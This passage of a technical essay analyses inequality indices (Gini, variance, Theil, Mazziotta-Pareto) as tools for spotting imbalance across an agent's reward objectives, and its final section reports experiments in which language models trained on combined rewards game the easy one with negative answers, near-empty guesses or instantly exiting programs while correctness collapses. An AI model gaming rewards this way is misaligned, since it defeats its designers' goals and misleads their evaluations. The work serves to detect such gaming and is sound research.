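One vector Lorenz-dominates another if its Lorenz curve is nowhere below the other's and is above it somewhere. For vectors with the same number of objectives and the same mean, this happens exactly when transfers from higher to lower scores could turn the second vector into the first, ignoring which objective is which. On the detour, the lowest-scoring objective supplies 23 per cent of the total, the lowest two supply 47 per cent and the lowest three supply 73 per cent. On the shortcut, the corresponding shares are 7, 37 and 67 per cent. The detour therefore Lorenz-dominates the shortcut, and the shortcut is more uneven on every index that satisfies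 anonymity and the principle of transfers, so an engineer comparing these two robots does not have to defend a choice among those indices.

Policies A and D from the previous section have crossing curves, and transfers show why. If we ignore which objective each score belongs to, we can turn A's scores (0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3) into D's in two steps. The first moves 0.2 from the highest score to one of the others, which reduces inequality. The second takes 0.1 from each of the two lowest scores and raises that same score to 0.7, which increases inequality. The transfer principle gives no way to weigh one change against the other, so how A and D compare depends on the index.

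In *The Welfare Approach to Measuring Inequality*, Schwartz and Winship compared income distributions in twelve countries around 1950 and found that the Lorenz curves crossed in 50 of the 66 pairs. The Gini coefficient ranked India eleventh and Sweden fourth, while the standard deviation of the logarithm of income ranked India third and Sweden eleventh. Curves for three or more objectives can also cross, but curves for two objectives with equal means cannot, because each has only one point between its ends.

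The economists Anthony Atkinson and Serge-Christophe Kolm connected these curves to welfare. Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, treated inequality as formally equivalent to risk. For two distributions with the same mean, everyone who values income with diminishing returns agrees on which is better only if the curves do not cross. Two operators who both dislike imbalance can therefore disagree about policies A and D. An operator who values each score at its logarithm prefers A (−3.72, against −3.93 for D). An operator who values each score x at x − x²/2 prefers D (1.27, against 1.26 for A).

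*More on the measurement of inequality* (Atkinson, 2008, written in 1973) examines which comparisons remain possible when curves cross. It uses third-order stochastic dominance, which in effect adds the assumption that a transfer matters more when it is lower in the distribution. Even with this assumption, A and D can't be ranked, because A has the higher minimum but also the higher variance.

All these results concern one good. Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990), in *Inequality and Welfare in Market Economies*, note that Atkinson's and Kolm's original theorems cover a fixed amount of income or of a single commodity, and that several commodities need a different treatment. A reward vector is more like several commodities than one.

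Comparing vectors with different means requires another axiom. Scale independence means that the index doesn't change when every score is multiplied by the same number, as with the Gini coefficient, while translation independence means that it doesn't change when the same number is added to every score, as with the variance. *Linear Inequality Concepts and Social Welfare* calls the first concept rightist and the second leftist, and credits Kolm (1976) with centrist measures. Dalton accepted neither axiom because he thought that raising all incomes by the same proportion or the same sum reduces inequality. For objectives, the choice of axiom depends on what a score of zero and a difference of one point mean.

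### Replication and the splitting of objectives

Replication invariance means that copying a whole population leaves inequality unchanged:

I(x₁, …, x_K) = I(x₁, x₁, …, x_K, x_K)

Under Dalton's principle of proportionate additions to persons, replicating a whole population leaves its measured inequality unchanged. This lets economists compare countries of different sizes. To compare a population of four with one of six, they can imagine three copies of the first and two of the second, which gives twelve people in each. The ordinary Gini coefficient obeys the axiom, but the version rescaled by K/(K − 1) does not.

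Designers rarely copy a whole reward vector, but they often split one objective into several. Suppose a language model scores 1 for correctness and 0 for brevity, which gives a Gini of 0.5. If its designer replaces the correctness score with one score for the final answer and another for the working, and both are 1, the vector becomes (1, 1, 0) and the Gini falls to 0.33. If the designer instead splits brevity into a score for few words and a score for few sentences, and both are 0, the vector becomes (1, 0, 0) and the Gini rises to 0.67. The model's answers are the same throughout. In general, with a scores of 1 and b scores of 0,

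G = b / (a + b)

so a designer could move the reading almost anywhere between 0 and 1 by dividing up the goals differently. Nothing comparable happens with incomes, because a census does not get to decide how many people a person is.

The gap between the best and worst scores is 1 in all these cases, because an exact duplicate adds no new highest or lowest value. This is an advantage over the Gini coefficient when the list of objectives is somewhat arbitrary. However, the gap can change if an objective is split into parts with different scores.

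Weighting the objectives is another remedy. If the two halves of correctness share its original weight, the weights for (1, 1, 0) are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and the weighted Gini returns to 0.5. *The Italian Municipality Equitable and Sustainable Well-being Index (MESWI)* (2026) takes a similar approach to combining social indicators into one index. It first combines the indicators within each of 12 domains and then combines the domain scores, so that a domain does not gain weight just because it has more indicators.

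Someone still has to decide which scores belong together. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reflective models from formative ones. In a reflective model, the indicators are interchangeable signs of one underlying quantity, so dropping one does not change what the index measures. In a formative model, each indicator is part of what the index measures, so dropping one leaves something out. Word count and sentence count are probably two signs of brevity and should share one weight. Distance from people and care of parcels are different kinds of safety, and a robot can be good at one and terrible at the other.

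### Unevenness within and between groups

Grouping objectives can hide this last kind of imbalance. On the shortcut, the robot scores 0.90 for parcel care and 0.20 for distance, so its average for safety is 0.55. Decomposable indices solve this by measuring unevenness within each group as well as between groups. *The Class of Additively Decomposable Inequality Measures* (Shorrocks, 1980) defines an index as additively decomposable if it equals a weighted sum of the inequality within each subgroup plus a contribution from the differences between subgroup means.

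For the variance, with K_g objectives in group g and a group mean of μ_g, the decomposition is

V = Σ_g (K_g/K) V_g + Σ_g (K_g/K) (μ_g − μ)²

Suppose we group parcel care and distance as safety, and speed and battery use as performance. The shortcut's total variance is 0.1025, of which unevenness within safety contributes 0.0613, unevenness within performance 0.0013, and the difference between the groups 0.04. The largest contribution comes from within safety, and an engineer who compared only the two group averages would miss most of the variance. In a more extreme case, Policy D scores 0.7 on one objective and 0.2 on the other in each group, so the group averages are equal and all of its variance lies within the groups.

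Shorrocks derives all the indices that decompose this way. Among those that do not depend on the mean, only the generalised entropy family from the previous section qualifies. The weight on group g is (K_g/K)(μ_g/μ)^α, so with Theil's L, where α is 0, each group is weighted by its share of the objectives.

The Gini coefficient does not decompose like this in general. Suppose the operator adds fire-exit clearance to the safety group and punctuality to the performance group. All three performance scores stay at 0.7. The safety scores for parcel care, distance and exit clearance change from (0.9, 0.3, 0.3) to (0.8, 0.6, 0.1), so their mean remains 0.5. The Gini coefficient within safety rises from 0.27 to 0.31, but the Gini coefficient for all six objectives falls from 0.19 to 0.18.

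This happens because the Gini coefficient depends on the differences between every pair of scores, including pairs from different groups. The total of the differences within safety grows from 1.2 to 1.4. But the distance score has moved much closer to the three performance scores, so the total of the differences across the two groups shrinks from 3.0 to 2.4. If every score in one group were above every score in the other, both before and after the change, the cross-group differences would depend only on the group means and the reversal could not occur. The variance rises from 0.050 to 0.053, as an engineer would hope.

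The Gini coefficient fails even a weaker requirement. Shorrocks (1984), in *Inequality Decomposition by Population Subgroups*, requires only that overall inequality be computable from each subgroup's size, mean and inequality. He proves that every index meeting this requirement is a monotonic transformation of an additively decomposable one. The Atkinson index meets it, and *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* explains that this index always rises when inequality rises in one group and does not fall in any other, provided the groups' sizes and means stay the same. A team that monitors safety and performance separately, and also wants an overall figure that agrees with those readings, should therefore avoid the Gini coefficient.

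### Penalising a region for uneven indicators

Official statisticians already score unevenness within a single unit. Italy's national statistics institute, Istat, rates the country's regions on many indicators of well-being, and it uses an index that lowers a region's score if its indicators are uneven. In the original Mazziotta-Pareto index, as *Modelling Territorial Dynamics through Statistical Mechanics* (2025) sets it out, statisticians first convert each indicator to a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10 across regions. For a region whose converted indicators have mean M and standard deviation S, the index is then

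MPI = M − S × (S/M) = M − S²/M

The penalty S²/M is the standard deviation times the coefficient of variation. Its sign changes from minus to plus if high values are bad, as in a poverty index.

*Measuring Well-Being Over Time* (Mazziotta and Pareto, 2017) describes the adjusted version that Istat uses. This version keeps the formula but uses a fixed minimum and maximum to rescale each indicator to roughly 70 to 130, so that one region's score no longer depends on the others. In a comparison of 30 countries on life expectancy, education, employment and income, the United States had by far the highest income but below-average life expectancy. It came first on an index based on the geometric mean and ninth on the adjusted index. Part of that difference may come from the scaling, which in the geometric index gave more influence to indicators that vary widely, such as income.

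Mazziotta and Pareto justify the penalty by asking whether a surplus in one indicator can make up for a deficit in another, not by appealing to fairness between indicators. For example, bottled water can replace tap water, but extra doctors cannot replace missing hospital beds. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues likewise treat inequality between people and imbalance between indicators as separate conditions. The principle of transfers applies to inequality between people, while imbalance between indicators falls under limited substitutability, where offsetting each further loss on a weak indicator takes a larger gain elsewhere.

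They give the example of one country that scores 0.5 on two indicators and another that scores 1 and 0. An arithmetic mean rates the two equally, which is acceptable only if the second country's success can fully offset its failure. With a geometric mean, the gain needed to offset a loss depends on the scores. For a robot on the shortcut, with speed at 1.00 and distance at 0.20, offsetting a very small loss of distance would take a gain in speed five times as large. With the minimum, no gain in speed could offset the loss.

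How much compensation to allow is partly a matter of values. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues derive their conditions from theories of human need and from strong sustainability, the view that produced goods cannot replace what nature provides. They acknowledge that someone with a weaker view of sustainability could accept more substitution. *Monitoring multidimensional phenomena with a multicriteria composite performance interval approach* (2021) reports a more technical argument, that non-linear or non-compensatory rules are advisable when weights are meant to express importance. The choice affects some units much more than others. When da Silva Vieira and colleagues applied 17 methods to ten fictitious countries, most gave similar rankings. The differences mainly concerned countries with unbalanced profiles and methods that derive their weights from the data.

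Researchers disagree about what "non-compensatory" means. Mazziotta and Pareto apply it to any index that does not allow full compensation, including their own. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues, including Mazziotta, reserve it for rules under which improving other indicators cannot raise the score above the limit set by the worst one. By that stricter standard, the Mazziotta-Pareto index is only partially compensatory, and its penalty for imbalance can be mild on its usual scale. When the robot's scores are rescaled to run from 70 to 130, the detour gets 114.9, the shortcut 111.8 and the hesitant detour 111.1. The same formula on the original scores from 0 to 1 gives 0.75, 0.61 and 0.68, which puts the shortcut last.

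For an engineer looking for gaming, the penalty is more useful than the final index, which can be low simply because the agent does badly at everything. Like the variance, though, the penalty doesn't distinguish policy A from policy B, since it is 0.15 for both. It also doesn't imply wrongdoing, since Istat lowers a region's score for unevenness whatever the cause.

The full index is also awkward as a measure of performance, because it can fall when one score rises and the others stay the same. If policy A's speed score rose from 0.9 to 1.0 and nothing else changed, its index on the original scale would fall from 0.30 to 0.28. An operator who chose robots by this index would therefore pick the slower of two otherwise identical machines. *A new class of composite indicators* (Mariani, Ciommi and Recchioni, 2022) shows that the index belongs to a wider family of penalised means, and the later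 version of the paper (Mariani, 2024) proves that these means are weakly monotone, which means that raising every indicator by the same amount never lowers the index.

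## Putting different objectives on a common scale

The calculations so far treat a score of 0.8 for speed and a score of 0.8 for distance from people as equal amounts of the same thing. Premise 2 is that a designer can make this true. This is hardly a problem for incomes, because they are all amounts of money. But a designer has to choose a unit and a zero point for each objective, and those choices can determine which agent looks suspicious.

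### Units decide the verdict

Suppose a car-washing robot has two objectives, the number of cars it washes per hour and the gallons of water it saves per car. Policy P scores (8, 2) and policy Q scores (5, 5), so their Gini coefficients are 0.3 and 0. If the operator records water in quarts instead, at four quarts to the gallon, P's scores become (8, 8) and Q's become (5, 20). P now has a Gini coefficient of 0 and Q has one of 0.3, although the robot's behaviour has not changed under either policy.

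If the operator multiplies the water score by 2, both policies have a Gini of 0.17. P looks more uneven with any smaller multiplier, and Q with any larger one. An operator can give any pair of positive scores a Gini of 0 by choosing units in which the two numbers are equal, or push the Gini towards its maximum of 0.5 by making one of the units very small.

Changing the formula doesn't help, because any statistic that is lowest only when all the scores are equal must rate Q as more even in gallons and P as more even in quarts.

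The Gini coefficient's scale independence doesn't help either, because it only means that the coefficient stays the same when every score is multiplied by the same number. Quadrupling only the water score can change the coefficient, just as recording half a country's incomes in pounds and the other half in pence would.

### Levels, differences and ratios

Social choice theorists, who study how to combine many people's interests into one judgment, have the same difficulty with well-being, which has no natural unit. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen asked which changes to the numbers representing well-being preserve the real information. A comparison is meaningful only if it stays true under all of those changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes several kinds of comparison, which apply to objectives as well as to people.

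A comparison of levels might be that the warehouse robot does at least as well on parcel care as on battery use. This stays true if the operator applies the same increasing function to every score. A comparison of differences might be that the robot gained twice as much speed as it lost distance. This stays true if the operator multiplies every score by the same positive number a and adds a constant bᵢ that can vary between objectives:

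xᵢ → a xᵢ + bᵢ

Comparing scores by ratio, such as saying that one is four times another, also requires a meaningful zero. Multiplying every score by the same number, xᵢ → a xᵢ, leaves the ratios unchanged, but adding constants generally changes them.

Ranking policies by their gap or variance requires both levels and differences to be comparable. If only levels are comparable, taking the square root of every score is allowed, but this changes the gaps of (9, 4) and (4, 0) from 5 and 4 to 1 and 2, reversing their order. Adding 6 to the water score preserves differences but turns P into (8, 8) and Q into (5, 11), which also reverses their ranking. The Gini and the coefficient of variation need comparable ratios too, because they divide by the mean.

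Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, give a version of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem for the case where nothing about well-being can be compared between people. If a ranking favours any change that makes everyone better off, does not jump when the well-being numbers change slightly, and ignores changes in those numbers that carry no information, it must follow one person's well-being and disregard everyone else's. A rule for combining incomparable objectives would likewise have to follow a single objective, such as speed, and one objective alone cannot be imbalanced. According to the Encyclopedia, Sen and Kevin Roberts produced the detailed analyses that trace Arrow's result to this lack of comparability. But Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, argues that even when levels and differences are comparable,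 the available rules must ignore a range of questions about distribution.

Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, apply this theory to the dimensions of a concept instead of to people. They find it less plausible that dimensions can be compared than that people's welfare can. Two people's welfare is the same kind of thing, but it seems nonsensical to them to ask whether someone is more courageous than honest. Dimensions can also have different types of scale. The robot's clearance in metres has a true zero, but an inspector who rates parcels as "poor", "fair" or "good" only ranks them. A theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya extends the impossibility to such mixtures of scales. Hedden and Nebel still think overall judgments are possible, because they consider the view of measurement behind the theorem too restrictive.

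An engineer can also treat the common scale as a judgment that needs to be justified. Giving full marks for 5 metres of clearance is a judgment about how much clearance is enough, and converting the figure to feet doesn't change it. The judgment need not be exact. Suppose the operator isn't sure how much clearance deserves full marks but is sure that it is at least 2 metres. The shortcut, with 1 metre of clearance, has a larger gap than the detour, with 4 metres, whenever full marks require more than about 1.43 metres, so the operator can trust that comparison without choosing an exact figure.

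### Negative rewards and penalties

Designers often express costs as negative rewards, such as −1 for each collision. The Gini coefficient then stops behaving like a measure of inequality. For (3, −2), the mean is 0.5 and the formula gives

G = (5 + 5) / (2 × 4 × 0.5) = 2.5

although the coefficient is supposed to stay below 1. For (2, −2), the mean is 0 and the coefficient is undefined. For (2, −3), it is −2.5. The Theil indices and the Atkinson index with ε = 1 also fail, because they use logarithms or a geometric mean.

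Adding a large enough constant to both scores removes negative values, but the Gini coefficient then depends on the constant. Adding 2 to (3, −2) gives a Gini of 0.5, adding 3 gives 0.36, and adding 10 gives 0.12. In episodes of fixed length, adding the same constant to a reward at every step does not change which policies are best, so a designer may have chosen that constant for convenience.

Economists find negative values in data on business income and capital gains. *The Gini coefficient and the case of negative values* (De Battisti, Porro and Vernizzi, 2019) reviews four ways of handling them. The two simplest are to replace them with 0 or to leave them out. In Italian survey data on households' financial capital gains for 2014, 8.6 per cent of the values were negative and the ordinary Gini was 3.38. Replacing the negative values with 0 lowered the Gini to 0.84, and leaving them out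 lowered it to 0.83.

Leaving out negative scores or replacing them with 0 discards the evidence most useful for detecting gaming. If a robot scores (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, −5) on four objectives, leaving out the −5 gives a Gini coefficient of 0, which means perfect balance. Replacing the −5 with 0 gives 0.25, the same result as for a penalty of only −0.05.

The other two methods keep the negative values and change what the formula divides by. Chen, Tsaur and Rhai proposed one in 1982, and Berrebi and Silber completed it in 1985. Negative values make the Lorenz curve dip below the horizontal axis, and this correction adds the area of the dip to the denominator, which keeps the index between 0 and 1. However, the index reaches 1 whenever the overall total is positive but all the scores except the highest add up to zero or less. Raffinetti, Siletti and Vernizzi, in *Inequality measures and the issue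 of negative income*, give the example of nine incomes of −5 and one of 45.01, which score almost exactly 1. One income of −45, eight of 0 and one of 45.01 also score almost exactly 1.

Raffinetti and colleagues instead divide by the largest value that the sum of differences could take, given the total T₊ of the positive scores and the total T₋ of the negative ones with their signs removed:

G_RSV = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2(K − 1)(T₊ + T₋))

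This gives 0.56 for the nine small losses and 1 for the single large one. It also works when the mean is zero or negative. But it can violate the principle of transfers. Moving 1 point from the middle score to the lowest turns (−1, 1, 4) into (0, 0, 4). This should reduce inequality, but the index rises from 0.83 to 1. De Battisti and colleagues found the same effect in the 2014 data, where using the smallest gains to cancel the losses raised the index from 0.88 to 0.99.

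With two objectives, both corrections are nearly useless. Both corrected indices equal 1 whenever one score is negative and the sum is positive, so they cannot distinguish (3, −2) from (3, −0.01).

De Battisti and colleagues suggest leaving out negative values when they make up less than 1 per cent of the data and replacing them with 0 when they make up 1 to 5 per cent. Above 5 per cent, they suggest using the correction by Raffinetti and colleagues, ideally alongside the ordinary Gini. With four objectives, one negative score is already 25 per cent of the data. For most reward vectors with penalties, the gap or the variance is a better choice, since neither needs a correction. For example, the gap is 5 for (3, −2) and 3.01 for (3, −0.01).

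### Which quantity to compare

An engineer must also choose which number to record for each objective. The options differ in whether they change when one objective is measured in a different unit or from a different zero point.

| Quantity | Unaffected by a new unit? | Unaffected by a new zero point? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw return | No | No |
| Share of the attainable range | Yes | Yes |
| Change since the start of training | No | Yes |
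| Share of the total reward | Only if the weight changes to match | No |

Raw return is the easiest measure to obtain, but it mixes rewards that accumulate differently. Suppose one objective gives a reward of 0.1 at every step and another gives a reward of 5 once, when the task is complete. If the agent completes the task in a 50-step episode, both returns are 5. If the episode lasts 500 steps and the agent behaves the same way, the returns are 50 and 5, and the Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.41.

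Raw numbers are also misleading for objectives where a higher value is worse. Suppose a language model is correct 90 per cent of the time and its answers use 90 per cent of the permitted length. The vector (0.9, 0.9) looks perfectly balanced. If the model then halves the length of its answers without losing accuracy, the vector becomes (0.9, 0.45) and the Gini rises to 0.17, although the model has improved. If brevity is scored instead as 1 minus the fraction of the permitted length used, the same change lowers the Gini from 0.40 to 0.12.

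How a designer reverses such an objective also matters. Biswas, Osika and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, reward low global warming with the reciprocal of the temperature rise. An increase from 1.5 to 2 degrees lowers this reward by 0.17, but an increase from 3 to 3.5 degrees lowers it by only 0.05. Other objectives, such as the length of an answer, have an ideal amount. For dimensions with such a "sweet spot", Hedden and Nebel advise measuring closeness to that amount.

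The share of the attainable range is

sᵢ = (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

where the minimum and maximum are the worst and best scores available on that objective. For a cost, the numerator is maxᵢ − xᵢ instead. Units and zero points cancel out, but the result depends on which policies count as available. Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025), in *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, take the limits from the Pareto front when they rescale a benchmark measure. For the warehouse robot, the front contains only the detour and the shortcut, so each objective's limits are the scores of those two policies. The detour becomes (0, 0, 0, 1) and the shortcut becomes (1, 1, 1, 0). The detour's Gini is now 0.75, the highest possible with four objectives, and the shortcut's is 0.25. The policy that was more even on the original scale has become as uneven as possible.

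A cheating agent can also distort the limits. If honest robots travel at up to 2 metres per second, one that travels at 1.5 gets a speed share of 0.75. If another robot exploits a faulty sensor and records 10 metres per second, the honest robot's share falls to 0.15 and it appears to neglect speed. The Encyclopedia describes a related objection to comparing people by how close each is to their best attainable outcome. It may be unfair to treat someone content with cheap food as equal in welfare to someone satisfied only by caviar. Likewise, an agent that reaches 90 per cent of the range on both an easy objective and a hard one has not necessarily done equally well on both.

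Measuring each objective by its change since the start of training removes the effect of its zero point and shows declines directly, such as the drop in accuracy in the run that Yuan and colleagues report. But an objective that starts near its maximum has little room to improve. If a model's format score rises from 0.98 to 1.00 and its accuracy from 0.30 to 0.70, the changes are 0.02 and 0.40, which have a Gini of 0.45, while the final scores have a Gini of only 0.09. Changes can also be negative, which makes the Gini unsuitable for many runs.

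Objective i's share of the total reward is wᵢxᵢ / Σ wⱼxⱼ, where wᵢ is its weight and xᵢ is the agent's score on it. The shares show which objectives supply most of the reward. However, dividing every weighted score by the same total doesn't change the Gini, so the shares are only as comparable as the weighted scores. Suppose an operator puts a weight of 0.7 on distance and 0.1 on each of three other objectives, and the robot scores 0.8 on all four. Distance supplies 70 per cent of the total and the Gini of the shares is 0.45, although the robot does equally well on everything. Penalties can also push shares outside the range of 0 to 100 per cent. Under equal weights, for example, scores of 3 and −2 give shares of 300 and −200 per cent.

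The weights in a weighted sum provide part of a common scale. An operator who chooses them has decided how much speed is worth a given loss of distance, so changes in the two objectives can be compared. But adding a constant to one objective's score would not change which policy has the highest weighted sum, so the weights don't determine where zero should be on each objective's scale. They are therefore a better basis for comparing weighted changes than weighted levels. If the weights are wrong, as in the earlier example of hacking, the weighted changes will be wrong too.

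No candidate is safe in every case. The share of the range is a reasonable default when the designer can set the limits in advance from what the task requires rather than from the agents under test. Weighted changes are useful alongside it for spotting an objective that falls during training.

### What multi-objective benchmarks measure

The standard benchmarking tools in multi-objective reinforcement learning are MO-Gymnasium, a library of more than 20 simulated tasks that return a vector of rewards, and MORL-Baselines, a companion library of more than 10 learning algorithms. *A Toolkit for Reliable Benchmarking and Research in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Felten, Alegre and colleagues, 2023) introduced MORL-Baselines and describes both libraries. MO-Gymnasium can normalise a single component of the reward, but the main performance measures apply to sets of policies rather than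 to the balance between one policy's objectives.

This is because most of the algorithms are meant to produce many policies, so that a user with any preference can find a suitable one. A user who cares almost entirely about speed needs a lopsided policy, so a good set will include one.

Hypervolume is the size of the region between a set of policies and a reference point, usually an estimate of the worst possible return on each objective. With the reference point at (0, 0), P covers an area of 8 × 2 = 16 and Q covers 5 × 5 = 25. These areas overlap by 10, so the hypervolume of the set is 31. Adding the very uneven policy (10, 0.5) raises it to 32.

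Changing the reference point can change the ranking. Q alone has a larger hypervolume than P alone when the reference point is (0, 0), but P is ahead by 96 to 75 when it is (0, −10). Teoh and colleagues also criticise hypervolume for depending on scale and favouring objectives with larger magnitudes. Recording water in quarts raises the hypervolume of P and Q from 31 to 124. But on a single task it multiplies every set's hypervolume by four, so the ranking stays the same if the operator also converts the reference point. The problem is more serious when researchers compare or average results from different environments. Teoh and colleagues' normalised version divides the agent's rescaled hypervolume by that of the best known front, but it still scores a set of policies.

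Expected utility assumes that each user has a vector of weights w and chooses the policy with the highest weighted sum. For a set F of reward vectors, it is the average result over the possible users:

EU(F) = E_w [ max over v in F of w · v ]

If the weight on cars washed is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, with the remainder on water saved, P and Q each have an expected utility of 5 on their own, although Q is perfectly even and P is not. Offering both raises the expected utility to 5.75, because each user can choose the policy that suits them better.

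Sparsity measures how widely spaced the policies in a set are, with lower values being better. For N policies,

S(F) = (1/(N − 1)) Σⱼ Σᵢ (Lⱼ(i) − Lⱼ(i + 1))²

where Lⱼ is the sorted list of the policies' scores on objective j. P and Q differ by 3 on each objective, so their sparsity is 9 + 9 = 18. In quarts it is 9 + 144 = 153. Sparsity resembles a dispersion statistic, but it compares different policies on the same objective, whereas imbalance compares different objectives under the same policy. With only one policy, the formula divides by zero.

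The libraries' other measures, maximum utility loss and inverted generational distance, compare a set with a reference front. Felten and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on which measures to prefer.

*Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026) flags pairs of policies with similar objective scores but very different behaviour. In its example, a submarine can collect treasure on the left or the right of a map, and the scores for treasure and time may not show which side it chose. Biswas and colleagues report a Gini coefficient, but it measures inequality between regions of the world, each represented by an agent, rather than between one agent's objectives.

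Two recent papers measure dispersion across the objectives of a single policy. *FairDICE* (2025) trains agents from recorded behaviour and reports Jain's index on a task with three goals, each of which gives a reward of 1 on a separate objective. The random behaviour in the data had an index of 0.710. A policy trained to maximise total reward favoured the nearest goal and scored 0.500. A policy trained to maximise Nash social welfare, the sum of the logarithms of the returns, scored 0.996 with a slightly lower total reward (0.082 against 0.086).

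Adema, Galliamov and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] FairDICE*, later found a coding error that had reduced the method to simple imitation in the continuous-action experiments. The error did not affect the three-goal task because its actions are discrete. They also examined a substitute for the logarithm that accepts negative returns. The Jain readings are meaningful because every objective is measured in the same unit, arrivals at a goal. The readings are not evidence of gaming, since the policy with the index of 0.500 was maximising exactly the total its designers had specified.

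Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, report the coefficient of variation across objectives and the lowest objective's score alongside hypervolume. They train policies with a generalised Gini welfare function, which sorts the scores from lowest to highest and gives the largest weight to the lowest. This function satisfies anonymity. That property is more reasonable here than for a robot's speed and battery use, because the objectives in this paper represent users.

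## Cases where gaming one objective starves another

Experiments by Li and colleagues provide the best support for premise 3, that gaming makes an agent's scores uneven. They trained language models on two rewards at once, one for correct work and one for something much easier, such as a short answer. In most runs that simply combined the two, the easy reward rose almost to its maximum while correct work became rare. They didn't calculate a dispersion statistic, but one can be calculated from the scores they published.

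### Why the easier reward wins

Li and colleagues call this failure multi-reward hacking. Let J_f(π) be the combined reward that a policy π can expect under the aggregation rule f, and let J*(π) be its expected true reward. The combined reward exhibits multi-reward hacking if, for every policy π_f that maximises it, there is some other policy π with

J_f(π_f) > J_f(π) and J*(π_f) < J*(π).

This is stricter than Skalse and colleagues' definition of a hackable proxy because training must aim for one of the two policies. It also applies only to the combination of rewards, so each separate reward can measure something valuable.

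Their mathematical model has one prompt and three possible actions, which we can call idling, taking a shortcut and making an honest attempt. Each action earns the two rewards with these probabilities:

| Action | Both rewards | Correctness only | Easy reward only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idling | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shortcut | η | 0 | 1 − η | 0 |
| Honest attempt | η | (1 − η)ρ | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

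The number η measures how compatible the rewards are. The number ρ is the chance that an honest attempt is correct when it doesn't earn both rewards, so a low ρ means a hard task.

An aggregation rule is symmetric if swapping the two rewards never changes the result, as with an equally weighted sum. Such a rule pays as much for a short wrong answer as for a long correct one. The shortcut's expected payment exceeds the honest attempt's by

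(1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(1, 0) − f(0, 0))

where f(1, 0) is the payment for one success and f(0, 0) the payment for none. The difference is positive unless η or ρ equals 1, because the shortcut always earns something and an honest attempt sometimes earns nothing.

The theorem concerns GRPO, a common method for training language models. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and measures how many standard deviations each response's reward lies above or below the group's average. This number, the advantage, determines how much more or less likely that response becomes. Li and colleagues prove that if every update equals its average value, the probability of the shortcut converges to 1 from any starting policy. The result holds when η and ρ are below 1, for any symmetric rule that rewards one success more than none and two at least as much as one.

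The shortcut can take over slowly. In one calculation, η is 0.1, ρ is 0.9, and the policy starts with a 45 per cent chance of an honest attempt and a 5 per cent chance of the shortcut. Honest attempts become more common at first, but the shortcut then takes over and reaches a probability of 99 per cent after 10,235 updates. If the true reward weights correctness at 0.9 and the easy reward at 0.1, the true reward rises early in the run and then falls towards 0.19, although always making an honest attempt would earn 0.83.

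Whether the takeover counts as hacking depends on what the designer wants. If only correctness matters, it is hacking whenever ρ is above 0. If the true reward gives correctness a weight of w_P and the easy reward a smaller weight of w_A, the takeover is hacking only when ρw_P > w_A. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and a ρ of 0.5, the shortcut is the better policy. An agent could therefore have the same scores in two projects but be gaming in only one of them.

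### Negative answers and instant programs

In the main experiments, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, for 500 steps on hard mathematics problems. They then tested it on 1,498 other problems, generating four responses to each. Their main measure, pass@4, is the share of problems with at least one correct response.

In one setting, any response with a negative final answer earned the easy reward. Only about 5 per cent of the problems have a negative answer, so this reward imitates a flaw in a grader. A model trained on correctness alone reached a pass@4 of 0.481 and gave negative answers 3.6 per cent of the time. When the researchers added the two rewards, negative answers rose to 99.9 per cent and pass@4 fell to 0.026, below the untrained model's 0.140. In one example, the model added a negative constant to the end of a sentence that only resembled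 reasoning.

A second setting rewarded responses shorter than 200 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes), which is something a designer might really want. Short correct solutions exist, but training on the sum of the rewards still cut the average response from 328 tokens to 9. The model wrote an answer template containing a guess, and its pass@4 was 0.138.

The brevity run is a less certain case of gaming than the run with negative answers. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, the base policy would be the untrained model, whose pass@4 of 0.140 was almost the same as the brevity run's. The untrained model's accuracy per response was lower, at 0.068 against 0.119 for the model that guessed. It used an average of 479 of the 512 tokens allowed, so it probably ran out of room on many problems. The brevity run is a clear failure only when compared with correctness-only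 training.

For programming, the researchers kept only problems whose human solution took at least 10 milliseconds on a large test input, which left 185 for testing. The easy reward went to programs that finished within 3 milliseconds, and no correct program did. Training on correctness alone gave a pass@4 of 0.325, and 31.8 per cent of programs finished within the limit. Training on the sum of the two rewards gave a pass@4 of 0.000, and 98.4 per cent of programs exited almost at once. With a looser limit of 60 milliseconds, which some correct programs can meet, pass@4 still fell to 0.096.

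### Other ways of combining the rewards

Adding rewards together is a crude method, so more careful methods might not fail in the same way. The main alternatives gave these results for Qwen3-1.7B on the mathematics problems.

| Training reward | Pass@4 with negative-answer reward | Share of negative answers | Pass@4 with brevity reward | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.140 | 0.007 | 0.140 | 479 |
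| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.036 | 0.481 | 328 |
| Equal sum | 0.026 | 0.999 | 0.138 | 9 |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 easy reward | 0.040 | 0.999 | 0.202 | 40 |
| Minimum of the two | 0.387 | 0.039 | 0.142 | 9 |
| Each reward normalised separately | 0.033 | 0.999 | 0.151 | 9 |
| Easy reward gated on correctness | 0.494 | 0.033 | 0.453 | 220 |

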